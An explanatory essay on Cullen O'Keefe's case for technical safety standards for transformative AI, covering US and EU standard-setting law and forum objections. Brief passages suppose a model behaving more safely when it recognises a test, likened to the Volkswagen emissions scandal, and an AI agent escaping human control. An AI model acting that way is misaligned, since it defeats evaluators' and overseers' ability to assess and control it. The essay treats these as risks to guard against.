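# Cullen O'Keefe's Case for Technical Safety Standards for Transformative AI

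## What the 2022 post argues and the terms it uses

"How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety" is a short essay on AI policy that the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 August 2022. The forum is a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them regard advanced AI as a serious danger. O'Keefe argues that safety practices for very powerful AI systems can spread through industry as technical standards and later become part of regulation, so people who work on AI safety should put effort into how standards are written.

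O'Keefe's author page on the forum, under the username Cullen, lists him as the post's only author. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a long survey of the field, also lists Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung as co-authors. O'Keefe held several legal and policy roles at OpenAI and later became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI. Leung had proposed a model of how research on AI strategy might influence developers and the people who shape the environment they work in. Anderljung was studying whether European AI rules would affect companies elsewhere, and posted on that subject eight days after this post. Standards were a natural next topic for O'Keefe. The EA Forum's *AI evaluations and standards* page records that he wrote in 2020 about how AI companies could regulate themselves without breaking antitrust law. Setting standards raises the same concern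 because it involves competitors agreeing on how they will all behave.

### Transformative AI, technical standards and their neighbours

The "TAI" in the title stands for transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky defined the term in 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as potential future AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He was explaining what the grantmaker Open Philanthropy meant to work on. He wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", so he defined the technology by its effect on society. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

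Defining TAI by its effects complicates writing standards for it, because nobody can test whether a model will have effects like those of the industrial revolution. A standard has to refer to things an engineer or auditor can check, such as what a system can do, how its developer tested it, and who may get access to it. In practice, a standard "for TAI" would therefore cover systems that might be on the way to having such effects.

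A technical standard is a written specification of how people should design, test or manage a product or process. Some standards allow products made by different people to work together. HTTP, for example, defines the format of messages between web browsers and servers. Other standards cover how an organisation operates. ISO 14001, for example, sets out how a company should manage its effects on the environment. AI safety standards would mostly resemble ISO 14001, describing how developers should assess and limit danger and only occasionally specifying the properties of a finished product.

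Standard-setting organisations (SSOs) develop and publish these documents. The Institute for Law & AI's list of international SSOs includes ISO, the general-purpose body that publishes ISO 14001; the IEC, which covers electrical technology; the IEEE, an association of engineers; and CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies that work closely together.

Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. But the two are often used together. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties in fairly general terms, and Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) expected standards from industry-led organisations to be a key part of implementing it, by guiding companies in assessing and reducing risks from their products.

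A standard also differs from a company's own policy. Since 2023, several frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. A company writes its own framework and can rewrite it alone, but changing an ISO standard requires agreement in a committee where its competitors also have a voice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the two kinds of document component by component, looking for similarities, gaps and conflicts, to help improve future risk management standards for frontier AI.

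O'Keefe's technical safety standards are most easily confused with another idea of the same name. In AI safety circles, "safety standard" often means a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Joshua Clymer, in the forum post *Safety standards*, defines it as a policy that a lab agrees or is legally required to follow. The policy has a triggering condition, which tracks the properties of a particular AI system, and obligations that apply once a system meets the condition. In Clymer's example, if a system is capable of autonomous replication (roughly, copying itself and keeping itself running without human help), its developer must spend at least 5% of the training costs on information security audits, over the course of a month, before deploying it. Clymer imagines a national AI agency setting and enforcing such rules with the help of outside experts, much as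 the US Food and Drug Administration requires safety tests of many drugs before their sale.

Clymer's rule could be a company promise or a statute, and no SSO has to be involved. The rule doesn't specify which test shows that a system can replicate, or how thorough an audit must be to count. A technical standard, which is O'Keefe's subject, can supply those details. The two ideas are therefore complementary, since the rule sets when a duty begins and the standard describes how to meet it.

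### Cihon's report of 2019

The post's one direct forerunner was Peter Cihon's report "Standards for AI Governance: International Standards to Enable Global Coordination in AI Research ...", published in April 2019 by the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Cihon started from a coordination problem. Governments were rushing out national AI strategies to speed up development at home, and labs had reasons to race one another. Both could lead to too little investment in safety and weaker regulatory oversight.

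Cihon proposed international standards as a remedy, or part of one. The forum post *Supporting global coordination in AI development* summarizes the case for them. Standards that many countries develop together and then use can support trust among governments and among developers. They can also spread concrete safety practices across borders and encourage partial openness, in which labs share information about dangers without having to share everything else.

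Cihon did not think the standards then in preparation would do all this on their own. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) quotes the report's warning that the standards might fall short of further policy objectives, "such as a culture of responsible deployment", and might not bring safety specifications into fundamental research. Cihon therefore wanted the leading AI labs to take part in setting standards. That makes sense, because committees without the people who understand the most advanced systems will write standards that don't address those systems.

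O'Keefe shares Cihon's diagnosis, but he gives more prominence to how regulators use a standard once it exists, while Cihon's title emphasizes coordination among countries and labs.

### The argument step by step

The case has four premises and a conclusion. Their numbering and wording are a reconstruction that relies on discussion of the post, and are not O'Keefe's.

1. Regulators often build their rules on standards that already exist.
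2. Standards take years to produce, so the work has to begin well before regulators need the result.
3. Some safety practices for advanced AI are definite enough to write down as standards.
4. Existing SSOs will not, left to themselves, deal with the dangers specific to transformative AI.

Therefore, people who work on AI safety should invest in standard-setting.

Most of the hoped-for benefit depends on the premise about regulators. A voluntary standard reaches only the companies that choose to follow it, which may well be the ones that were already careful, while regulation also reaches the rest. If regulators ignored existing standards and wrote their rules from scratch, a good standard could still spread good practice among willing companies, but it would do little about a reckless developer.

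The premise has decent general support. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) lists helping to develop regulation for new technology among the ordinary functions of standards, along with smooth markets, interoperability and consumer safety. The Institute for Law & AI also describes a weaker form of influence, "para-regulation", in which a standards body imposes no substantive rule but settles the basic concepts and terms that later regulation will use. So a standard might matter to a regulator who never adopts it. Still, "often" is a claim about frequency across many industries, and it doesn't show how regulators will treat AI.

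If regulators adopt whatever standards already exist, they will adopt a poor standard as readily as a good one. So even someone who doubts that standards can capture much of what makes AI safe might still want to take part in setting them, to stop a committee from publishing a document that lets companies, and then governments, believe the matter is settled.

The claim that standards take years to develop makes the work more urgent. If a committee could produce a sound standard in three months, it would be sensible to wait until researchers had found out which practices work and a legislature had shown interest. But if the job takes years, waiting means that the legislature will act before a suitable standard exists. The long lead time can also count against the whole plan. If transformative AI arrives before a committee can finish, even an early start will be too late, and the effort would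 have done more good on work that produces results sooner.

Starting early is also in tension with the claim that there are practices ready to write down, because the earlier the work begins, the less anyone knows about which practices deserve a standard. Narayanan and colleagues say that AI standards are hard to establish because the field lacks universal definitions and the number of possible uses has exploded. Those difficulties concern AI in general, and systems that do not exist yet present a further problem. O'Keefe needs only *some* practices to qualify, but the argument's value depends on which ones. If the practices that qualify turn out to be record-keeping and access control, while methods for keeping a very capable system from acting against its developers' wishes remain a research problem, then all four premises could be true and the conclusion could still recommend something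 of minor use. If no worthwhile practice qualifies, the argument fails, since the safety community would have nothing to propose to a standards committee.

Without the remaining premise, the claim of neglect, the others support the conclusion that standards matter and that ISO and its counterparts should carry on. Work by the safety community makes a difference only if the existing bodies would otherwise leave out something important. Cihon's 2019 warning is evidence that they might, although he was judging the standards under way at that time. This premise is also the most likely of the four to change, because SSOs can take up new subjects and new people can join their committees. It also matters who does the work when the bodies fall short. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* finds that the regulated companies themselves are doing much of what the AI Act had assumed public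 bodies would do.

Even if all four premises are true, "should invest" does not quite follow. The conclusion also assumes that the effort would do more good in standard-setting than in its next best use. Safety researchers are few, and working on committee drafts would take time from their research. O'Keefe cautions in a footnote about the demands on researchers' time. This does not defeat the argument, since lawyers, policy staff and standards specialists could do much of the work. But it does make the conclusion a matter of how much to invest and whose time to use, which the premises alone cannot settle.

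O'Keefe acknowledges that standards have limits and that participants with different aims and incentives have difficulty reaching consensus. O'Keefe also criticizes many SSOs for a lack of transparency, and notes that a reader may have to pay hundreds of dollars to see a single standard, even when a regulation relies on it. These criticisms are about how SSOs operate, and a supporter of standards could treat them as problems to fix.

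### Reception

By March 2025 the post had 15 comments and 128 points, the forum's tally of readers' votes. The posts in O'Keefe's series on "law-following AI", which ran on the same forum between April and August 2022, earned fewer points, between 13 and 35 each. Anderljung's post on the reach of European AI rules earned 109.

In a comment, Cihon welcomed the renewed call for safety standards and agreed that they can prepare the way for regulation, but had a reservation about how much they influence the most advanced developers. Seb Krier also supported the call and described the area as under-explored, since he had seen little about standards in the effective altruism world since Cihon's report. Other commenters doubted that standards could do much for the alignment of very advanced systems.

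BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, listed the post as an optional reading for the fourth unit of its 2023 governance course, *AI standards and regulations*. The unit's main readings included "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" and "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks", along with "Safety Evaluations and Standards for AI", a talk by the evaluation researcher Beth Barnes.

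## How a voluntary standard becomes part of the law

The United States and the European Union both had established procedures for giving privately written standards legal force long before either tried to regulate AI. O'Keefe's first premise, that regulators often build on existing standards, depends on procedures like these. The EU has since used its procedure for AI, and the dates from that process provide a check on his second premise, that standards take years.

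### Incorporation by reference in the United States

In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress told federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where they can instead of writing their own. Circular A-119, a policy document from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, gives the detailed instructions. To count as a voluntary consensus standard, a technical standard must come from a body that works openly, balances the interests of its participants, hears appeals and decides by consensus. A frontier developer's own safety policy would not qualify, nor would a document that three labs had agreed on among themselves.

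Agencies keep a good deal of freedom over whether to use a voluntary standard. The Federal Aviation Administration's order *Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2024) requires employees to use such standards in their regulatory work unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. "Impractical" covers many cases, including when a standard would be inadequate, inefficient or less useful than another.

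An agency that wants to adopt a standard names it, by number and edition, in a proposed rule and invites public comment. It then needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register, who checks that the people affected can reasonably obtain the document. Finally, it publishes a rule that cites the standard without copying it, which is called incorporation by reference. Once the rule takes effect, the cited text has the same legal force as if the agency had printed it in full. This applies only to the cited edition, so when the standard-setting organization publishes a better one, the agency normally has to amend its rule to adopt it. AI testing methods can change within months, so a rule could easily end up requiring an outdated test.

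Agencies can also give a standard a lesser role. The FAA, for example, may accept one as a "means of compliance", meaning one way to satisfy a more general rule.

The regulation of button batteries, the coin-shaped cells in remote controls and toys, is an example of this procedure. These batteries can kill a small child who swallows one, and in 2022 Congress passed Reese's Law, which ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission to regulate them. The standards body UL already had a standard for products that contain them, UL 4200A, with an edition from 2020. According to the Commission's account in *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025), its final rule incorporates UL 4200A by reference, including requirements for product performance and warnings. Companies must now follow UL 4200A for products the rule covers.

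But Reese's Law required labels on the packaging of batteries sold separately, and UL 4200A had no requirements for these. Commission staff reviewed 14 existing documents from the United States, Australia and international bodies and found that none met the statute on its own, so the Commission wrote that part of the rule itself.

As O'Keefe's first premise predicts, the regulator used the available standard and wrote its own text only where it found a gap. A statute also required it to act. Circular A-119 gives no agency power over AI developers, so regulators could leave an American AI safety standard unused until Congress gave them that power.

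Some evidence suggests that federal agencies usually use a voluntary standard when a suitable one exists. Reczek counted 83 standards that agencies had written for themselves and were using in place of voluntary ones, with only two added in the 2024 fiscal year. The Access Board, which writes accessibility rules for buildings and technology, reported none of its own and about 25 voluntary standards that it incorporates by reference. Eighty-three is a small number for a government of that size, even though it leaves out the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately. But agencies do not have to report a standard of their own where no similar voluntary one exists. The count is therefore evidence only of what regulators do when they have a voluntary standard to choose, and none would have existed for most of the dangers O'Keefe has in mind.

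Agencies also turn standards down. The Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a voluntary standard on lead in candle wicks as technically unsound. It wrote its own rules for bunk beds because the existing standard did too little to stop children from getting trapped. So regulators don't adopt poor standards as readily as good ones, at least when they know the product. The Commission's staff worked on voluntary standards for 88 products or hazards in one year. An agency new to frontier AI would find it harder to tell which standards were unsound.

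### Harmonised standards in the European Union

US agencies usually look for an existing standard. In the EU, the legislature writes general requirements into a law and the European Commission asks standards bodies to supply the details.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for sorting job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk use, meaning one that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as companies that sell this software, to have a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product and for deciding who is responsible for what. The Act does not specify what these procedures must contain for an auditor to accept them.

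In May 2023, while the Act was still a bill, the European Commission formally requested standards from CEN and CENELEC. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping, cybersecurity and quality management. The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work, and one of its working groups drafted the quality management standard. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the draft as turning Article 17 into concrete controls that an organisation can put in place and audit.

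On 30 October 2025 the draft entered "enquiry", the stage when national standards bodies comment and vote. A second ballot, the Formal Vote, usually follows. CEN and CENELEC adopted the finished standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

At that point EN 18286 still had no special legal effect. The Commission first has to compare a finished standard with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission finds that the standard accurately reflects the law, it has the reference published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, which gives the standard a presumption of conformity. The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026. If the CV-sorting company follows the standard, authorities must now presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may still comply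 in some other way, but then it has to demonstrate that it meets those requirements.

Other companies have a stronger reason to follow standards. EU law lets makers of some products, such as toys, assess their own goods if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards. For a product that is also a high-risk AI system, the amended AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the system (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation). A manufacturer that uses its own methods instead may have to pay an outside assessor.

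### The AI Act's late standards

The Commission's 2023 request set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In October 2025 they agreed to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft with a positive result at enquiry could skip the Formal Vote, which saves months. The committee would address comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version, which it would start immediately after publication, so a standard could be published with reviewers' objections unresolved. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary.

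The standards shop iTeh Standards lists in its catalogue the planned and actual dates for three of the drafts, *prEN 18286*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

| Subject | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | Adopted July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | Planned for January 2027 |
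| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | Planned for May 2027 |

The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also reached enquiry only in May 2026. That July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard, the first standard published in support of the Act.

By then the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Its preamble lists the late standards as one reason, along with late guidance, late "common specifications" (a substitute the Commission can write itself) and delays in setting up national authorities,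 so JTC 21's delay was only part of the cause. Still, under the original date the CV-sorting company would have had to comply ten weeks before the first harmonised standard took effect.

The history of EN 18286 supports the premise that standards take years. The Commission requested it more than three years before companies were due to need it, but it took almost three years and five months from request to citation. EN 18286 covers quality management, for which industry has had an ISO standard, ISO 9001, since the 1980s. A standard for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities would have much less earlier work to build on.

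O'Keefe's timing looks good too. The post appeared nine months before the Commission's request, so someone who acted on it immediately could have been ready when JTC 21 began drafting standards for the Act.

The case for an early start was based on the assumption that a legislature would go ahead without a suitable standard. The EU did pass its law first, but then it postponed its own rules, partly to give the standards time to catch up. The delay meant 16 months without binding duties for recruitment software. This is another reason to start early, but also a reason to be wary of basing laws on standards. A slow committee can delay a law that depends on its standards, and a company that dislikes the law has little reason to help the committee finish sooner.

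The amended Act requires the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer satisfy the AI Act and existing product-safety law together.

### Paying to read a binding standard

Article 17 is free to read, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 for sale as a PDF. O'Keefe had complained about such charges, and a commenter under the post added that digital locks often make purchased copies awkward to open. The commenter pointed to a petition with 22,526 signatures asking the Australian parliament for free or affordable access to standards, including those that legislation makes mandatory. New Zealand's government already paid for free access to building standards. The commenter wanted AI safety standards to be open from the start, and Cihon agreed that SSOs should make standards openly available.

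Courts in both the United States and Europe have moved in that direction. In 2013, ASTM and two other SSOs sued the US non-profit Public.Resource.Org for copyright infringement because it had posted copies of standards that agencies had incorporated by reference. In September 2023, a federal appeals court in Washington held that posting such standards for non-commercial purposes was fair use. The SSOs kept their copyright, and the ruling does not require them to give copies away.

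The same non-profit and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that such harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The ruling concerned requests for documents the Commission holds. It did not abolish copyright in standards, and shops still sell EN 18286.

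SSOs reply that sales of standards fund their work. Without that income, they would have to charge participants more or ask governments for money. The American judges were not persuaded that free posting had hurt sales much, but the argument still has some weight because committees that meet for years need funding. Frontier AI developers could easily cover the sums involved, but relying on them would give the regulated companies even more influence over the text.

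The price of a standard matters less to a large developer, which will buy whatever it needs, than to outsiders who might notice that the standard is weak. Independent safety researchers can't criticise a standard they can't read, and they would do better to see the text before it is adopted. The drafting process has also drawn complaints. The EU's Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, asked the European Commission detailed questions about how open and inclusive the work on AI standards was. On 27 November 2026, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency from the organisations that develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

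### Law without a formal standard

The standards JTC 21 was writing concern high-risk uses like recruitment. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones. The EU had independent experts draft a code of practice explaining these duties instead of waiting for an SSO to do so. They drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. This took about ten months, roughly a quarter of the time EN 18286 took. The code is free to read, and signing it is voluntary. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

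Much of the code's safety chapter builds on what frontier developers were already doing under their own safety frameworks, and parts of it borrow from older industries. Commitment 8, for example, requires a signatory to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The signatory must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. DG CNECT, the Commission department in charge of digital policy, notes in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

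The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council note in the Omnibus that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, although a provider may rely on one that the Commission has judged adequate. Under the Act, this arrangement lasts only until a harmonised standard exists.

This weakens the link between O'Keefe's first premise and the conclusion. Regulators did build on existing practice, as the premise implies, but most of that practice was in company policies and expert drafts, and no SSO had turned it into a standard. In 2025, a safety researcher who wanted to affect the EU's rules for frontier models would probably have done more good by commenting on the code than by joining JTC 21.

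The code leaves details that a standard could specify. DG CNECT needed a report to interpret Commitment 8 that included a legal analysis of its wording and purpose and a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

California relies on standards even more loosely. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. SB 53 doesn't name a particular standard or require developers to adopt one. But if an SSO published a good standard for testing dangerous abilities, developers would have to take it into account when describing their approach, and California would not need to amend the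 law. Until then, the clause refers mostly to whatever the companies agree is best practice.

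## Whether standards can capture safety practices for the most advanced AI

O'Keefe's third premise is that some safety practices for advanced AI are definite enough to write down as standards. His post lists several candidates. Cihon called them promising in the comments but wondered how many safety experts supported them. He suggested a recurring survey asking experts how mature each practice was and which ones SSOs should take up first. A practice can be worth trying in one lab but still too unsettled for a committee to write into a standard that regulators may later cite.

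### Process standards and performance standards

Whether standards can capture safety practices for the most advanced AI depends largely on the type of standard. A process standard sets out what people must do, such as who tests a system, what they record and who approves its release. A performance standard sets the result a system must reach and lets the developer work out how to reach it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard for AI. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work as a whole, but sets no score that a model has to achieve. The four-fifths rule, an American test for possible discrimination in hiring, is an example of a performance requirement. If software shortlists 50 of every 100 men who apply, it should shortlist at least 40 of every 100 women. An auditor can check that with simple arithmetic, but the number may not suit every country. In *Can we standardise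 the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi report an interviewee's warning that a standard following this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom because of equality law.

Performance standards also need a test that stays meaningful for as long as the standard is in force. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the best score rose from 43.9% when the exam came out in 2020 to 86.4%, achieved by GPT-4, by 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores then bunched near the top, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and companies stopped reporting them. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. If a committee had started work in 2020 on a standard requiring extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80%, the standard might have appeared just as the leading models passed that threshold. MMLU measures knowledge, not danger, but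 a test of dangerous abilities can also stop distinguishing between the leading models.

A system can also pass a test without being safe. Krier asked in a comment what the Volkswagen emissions scandal would look like for TAI. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official test and pollute less during it. A model that could distinguish a test from ordinary use might similarly behave more safely during the test, even if nobody at the company developing it intended this. Krier thought good standards would first require a lot of work on measurement and assessment.

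Process standards avoid most of these difficulties, but a company can fill every role and complete every record they require and still release a dangerous model because its tests missed the danger.

### Objections in the comments

Cihon cautioned that standards have difficulty influencing the most advanced developers. Normally the leaders work out good practices and standards spread them to everyone else, which raises the minimum level of safety. This makes standards less suited to alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, because the most dangerous systems will presumably come from the leaders. Cihon thought this obstacle could be overcome, but only by departing from the usual path of standardisation.

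Raising the minimum is still useful because other companies may soon build models like the leader's, and some of them will have smaller safety teams. But if the standard takes three years, they may build those models before it is finished. Standards therefore suit practices that don't go out of date with each new model, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

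Another commenter doubted the whole approach, arguing that a developer that wants to be safe will have to do more than any standard requires, so complying with "paragraph 23 subsection d" would only be a distraction. The commenter added that standards might slow the most responsible developers while an irresponsible one ignored them and built artificial general intelligence first.

A third commenter, who worked in the field, replied that SSOs had solved hard coordination problems before. Web browsers from different companies all use HTTP and run JavaScript, largely because of bodies like the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The commenter added that leading AI developers would have the money to take part in standard-setting, and that public scrutiny would give them a reason to. The sceptic answered that web protocols had led to many security flaws, and that engineers had often patched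 the technology only after something went wrong. The supporter then pointed out that WhatsApp, Skype and other messaging services had adopted the Signal encryption protocol, and that people often fix weaknesses quickly when a protocol has so many users. The sceptic accepted that standards can help with security but still expected them to distract from alignment.

The web is a weaker precedent than the supporter suggested. Browser makers adopt HTTP because a browser that can't communicate with servers is useless. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish such standards, which make technologies work together, from standards that deal with harm to other people. A company can sell its product without following a safety standard, so it usually follows one only if it faces pressure from regulators or customers, or has a reputation to protect. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, also use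 the record of earlier digital technologies to support governing AI through voluntary consensus standards. But they defend this only as a "second-best" approach for when practical constraints rule out ideal governance.

Encryption is a closer comparison, because it has to withstand people who are trying to defeat it. But cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker must be unable to do, while nobody has an equally exact definition of alignment for a very capable model. As a result, outsiders can't attack an alignment standard the way they attack a published protocol.

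The worry about careless developers applies less to O'Keefe's plan, because regulators would eventually make the standards binding. Developers in countries that don't regulate would still not be bound by them.

Another reply conceded that standards would not specify how to solve alignment but argued that they could still help in other ways. They could steer research towards useful subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They could slow an AI agent's escape from human control, for instance by restricting its access to the internet. Countries could also use shared standards as a basis for monitoring one another's AI development.

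This is the most persuasive of the replies because it requires so little of a standard. An engineer can already specify restrictions on internet access, and an auditor can check them. Interpretability is less ready to be standardized. Leading interpretability researchers have warned that studies in their field leave a lot of room for subjective interpretation unless hypotheses are tested extensively. Some explanations look correct but fail basic checks. A standard that required developers to explain their models' inner workings today could reward explanations that merely look convincing.

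One commenter worried that committees might rush to adopt a standard that later loses out, and pointed to the Protocol Wars, a long dispute over the rules for connecting computer networks. ISO tried to write standards for the internet, but most support went to the IETF and other newer groups. The losing side mostly wasted its effort, but a mistaken safety standard could do more damage if a regulator gave it legal force.

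### Trailing-edge and leading-edge issues

Roberts and Ziosi (2025) provide the most direct evidence on whether SSOs can cope with advanced AI. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards at ISO and similar bodies, people at rival organisations, and people in government and business who use the standards. They wanted this mix because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them.

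The interviews concerned one problem, unfair bias in large language models. Researchers know a good deal about reducing bias in software that sorts people into groups, such as a program that accepts or rejects job applicants. But a language model produces text for many purposes, and its developer keeps updating it, so it is much harder to say what a fair result would be. Committees can't pass a standard without consensus. One ISO/IEC report on bias treats it as a special case of inaccuracy and does not directly address fairness.

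Interviewees thought well of the SSOs' procedures and reputation but described low adoption of AI standards. Some companies, including Anthropic, have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, but the paper treats this as an exception. Companies also face many similar documents from industry groups and government institutes, and some interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. Models change so often that certificates for individual models could lose their value soon after they are issued, so certifying the organisation may make more sense.

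Participation was also uneven. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries, but one interviewee estimated that a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent, which supports Cihon's point about the leaders. Bringing in more people also has a drawback, since newcomers sometimes reopen questions that a committee had almost settled.

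Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional SSOs should keep to "trailing-edge" issues, meaning well-established problems for which a general procedure is enough. "Leading-edge" issues, such as the newest methods for testing models, should go to organisations that can work faster. These organisations, which Roberts and Ziosi call regulatory intermediaries, stand between a general rule and the companies that have to apply it, and supply the missing detail. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, and the industry consortium MLCommons might supply the benchmark.

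They considered two alternatives. New organisations could replace ISO, as happened with the internet. But companies have less reason to cooperate on safety than on making their products compatible, and ISO already has a certification system and influence with governments. ISO could also use its faster procedures more often, but these are still slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to get the text they want.

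Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, are obvious candidates to act as intermediaries. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* credits them with technical expertise, international connections and the ability to bring people together. In 2025, however, Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' ties with SSOs looked weak, while MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, already had formal links to the ISO/IEC committee.

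The division of labour is sensible, but if the standard requires only "an evaluation" and an industry group chooses the evaluation, the companies under scrutiny may end up deciding the most important part. The evidence also comes from a single case, which Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge does not represent every area. Fairness is unusually contested, whereas almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help someone make a biological weapon. A committee on biological weapons would therefore argue less about values, but probably more about the science, because researchers have studied bias for longer.

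### Company frameworks and international standards

The companies' own safety frameworks are a natural source of practices to standardise. In October 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk, mainly ISO 31000, on risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management for AI. It also used ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety in standards, and ISO 14971, on medical devices.

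The frameworks and the standards have the same overall structure. Both assign responsibility for risk, usually involving senior managers in the final decision, and both call for regular revision. They differ more in how they handle each step.

| Step | International standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A procedure for identifying them | Mostly a list chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons |
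| Setting limits | Based on how likely and how severe the harm is | Based mostly on what the model can do |
| Analysing risks | Several techniques together | Mainly tests of the model |
| Deciding what to do | Judge the risk before and after adding safeguards | Link test results to safeguards or release, seldom with two separate judgements |

The row on limits matters most for performance standards. In aviation, catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Frontier developers mostly describe in words a catastrophe they want to avoid, and they rarely connect their thresholds to a probability. The Initiative also found it unclear how their test results translate into real-world risk. Aviation engineers can estimate failure rates from decades of flights and component tests, but AI developers have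 no comparable data for a disaster that has never happened. A committee therefore can't set an equivalent numerical limit for AI, but it could require developers to explain why they chose a threshold and how likely they think the harm would be.

In some respects the companies were ahead of the standards. Some of their frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly addresses. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs deeper tests if it finds them. General risk standards rarely include such triggers.

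In some areas, AI companies could learn from older industries. Most of the companies' frameworks do not make clear whether the people in charge of risk will get enough resources to do the job. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar medical device only after systematically examining how the differences might create hazards. AI companies also compare a new model with others to decide how much testing it needs, but the Initiative could not tell whether they examine the differences as carefully. A committee could adapt the medical device rule without waiting for a breakthrough in alignment.

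This qualifies Cihon's objection. Frontier developers may know more than any committee about training and testing models, but they are new to managing catastrophic risk, and standards could improve how they manage it.

### Perplexity as a possible yardstick

A standard might require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model's general ability passes some limit. The committee writing it would need a way to measure general ability. One candidate is perplexity, which is easy to calculate but may be a poor basis for a standard.

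Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each successive token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, while one that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

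Perplexity looks like good material for a standard because it is a single number that anyone with the right access to a model can calculate. A committee would need to agree on a fixed set of test passages, keep them out of the training data, and account for differences in how models divide text into tokens. SSOs routinely settle details like these.

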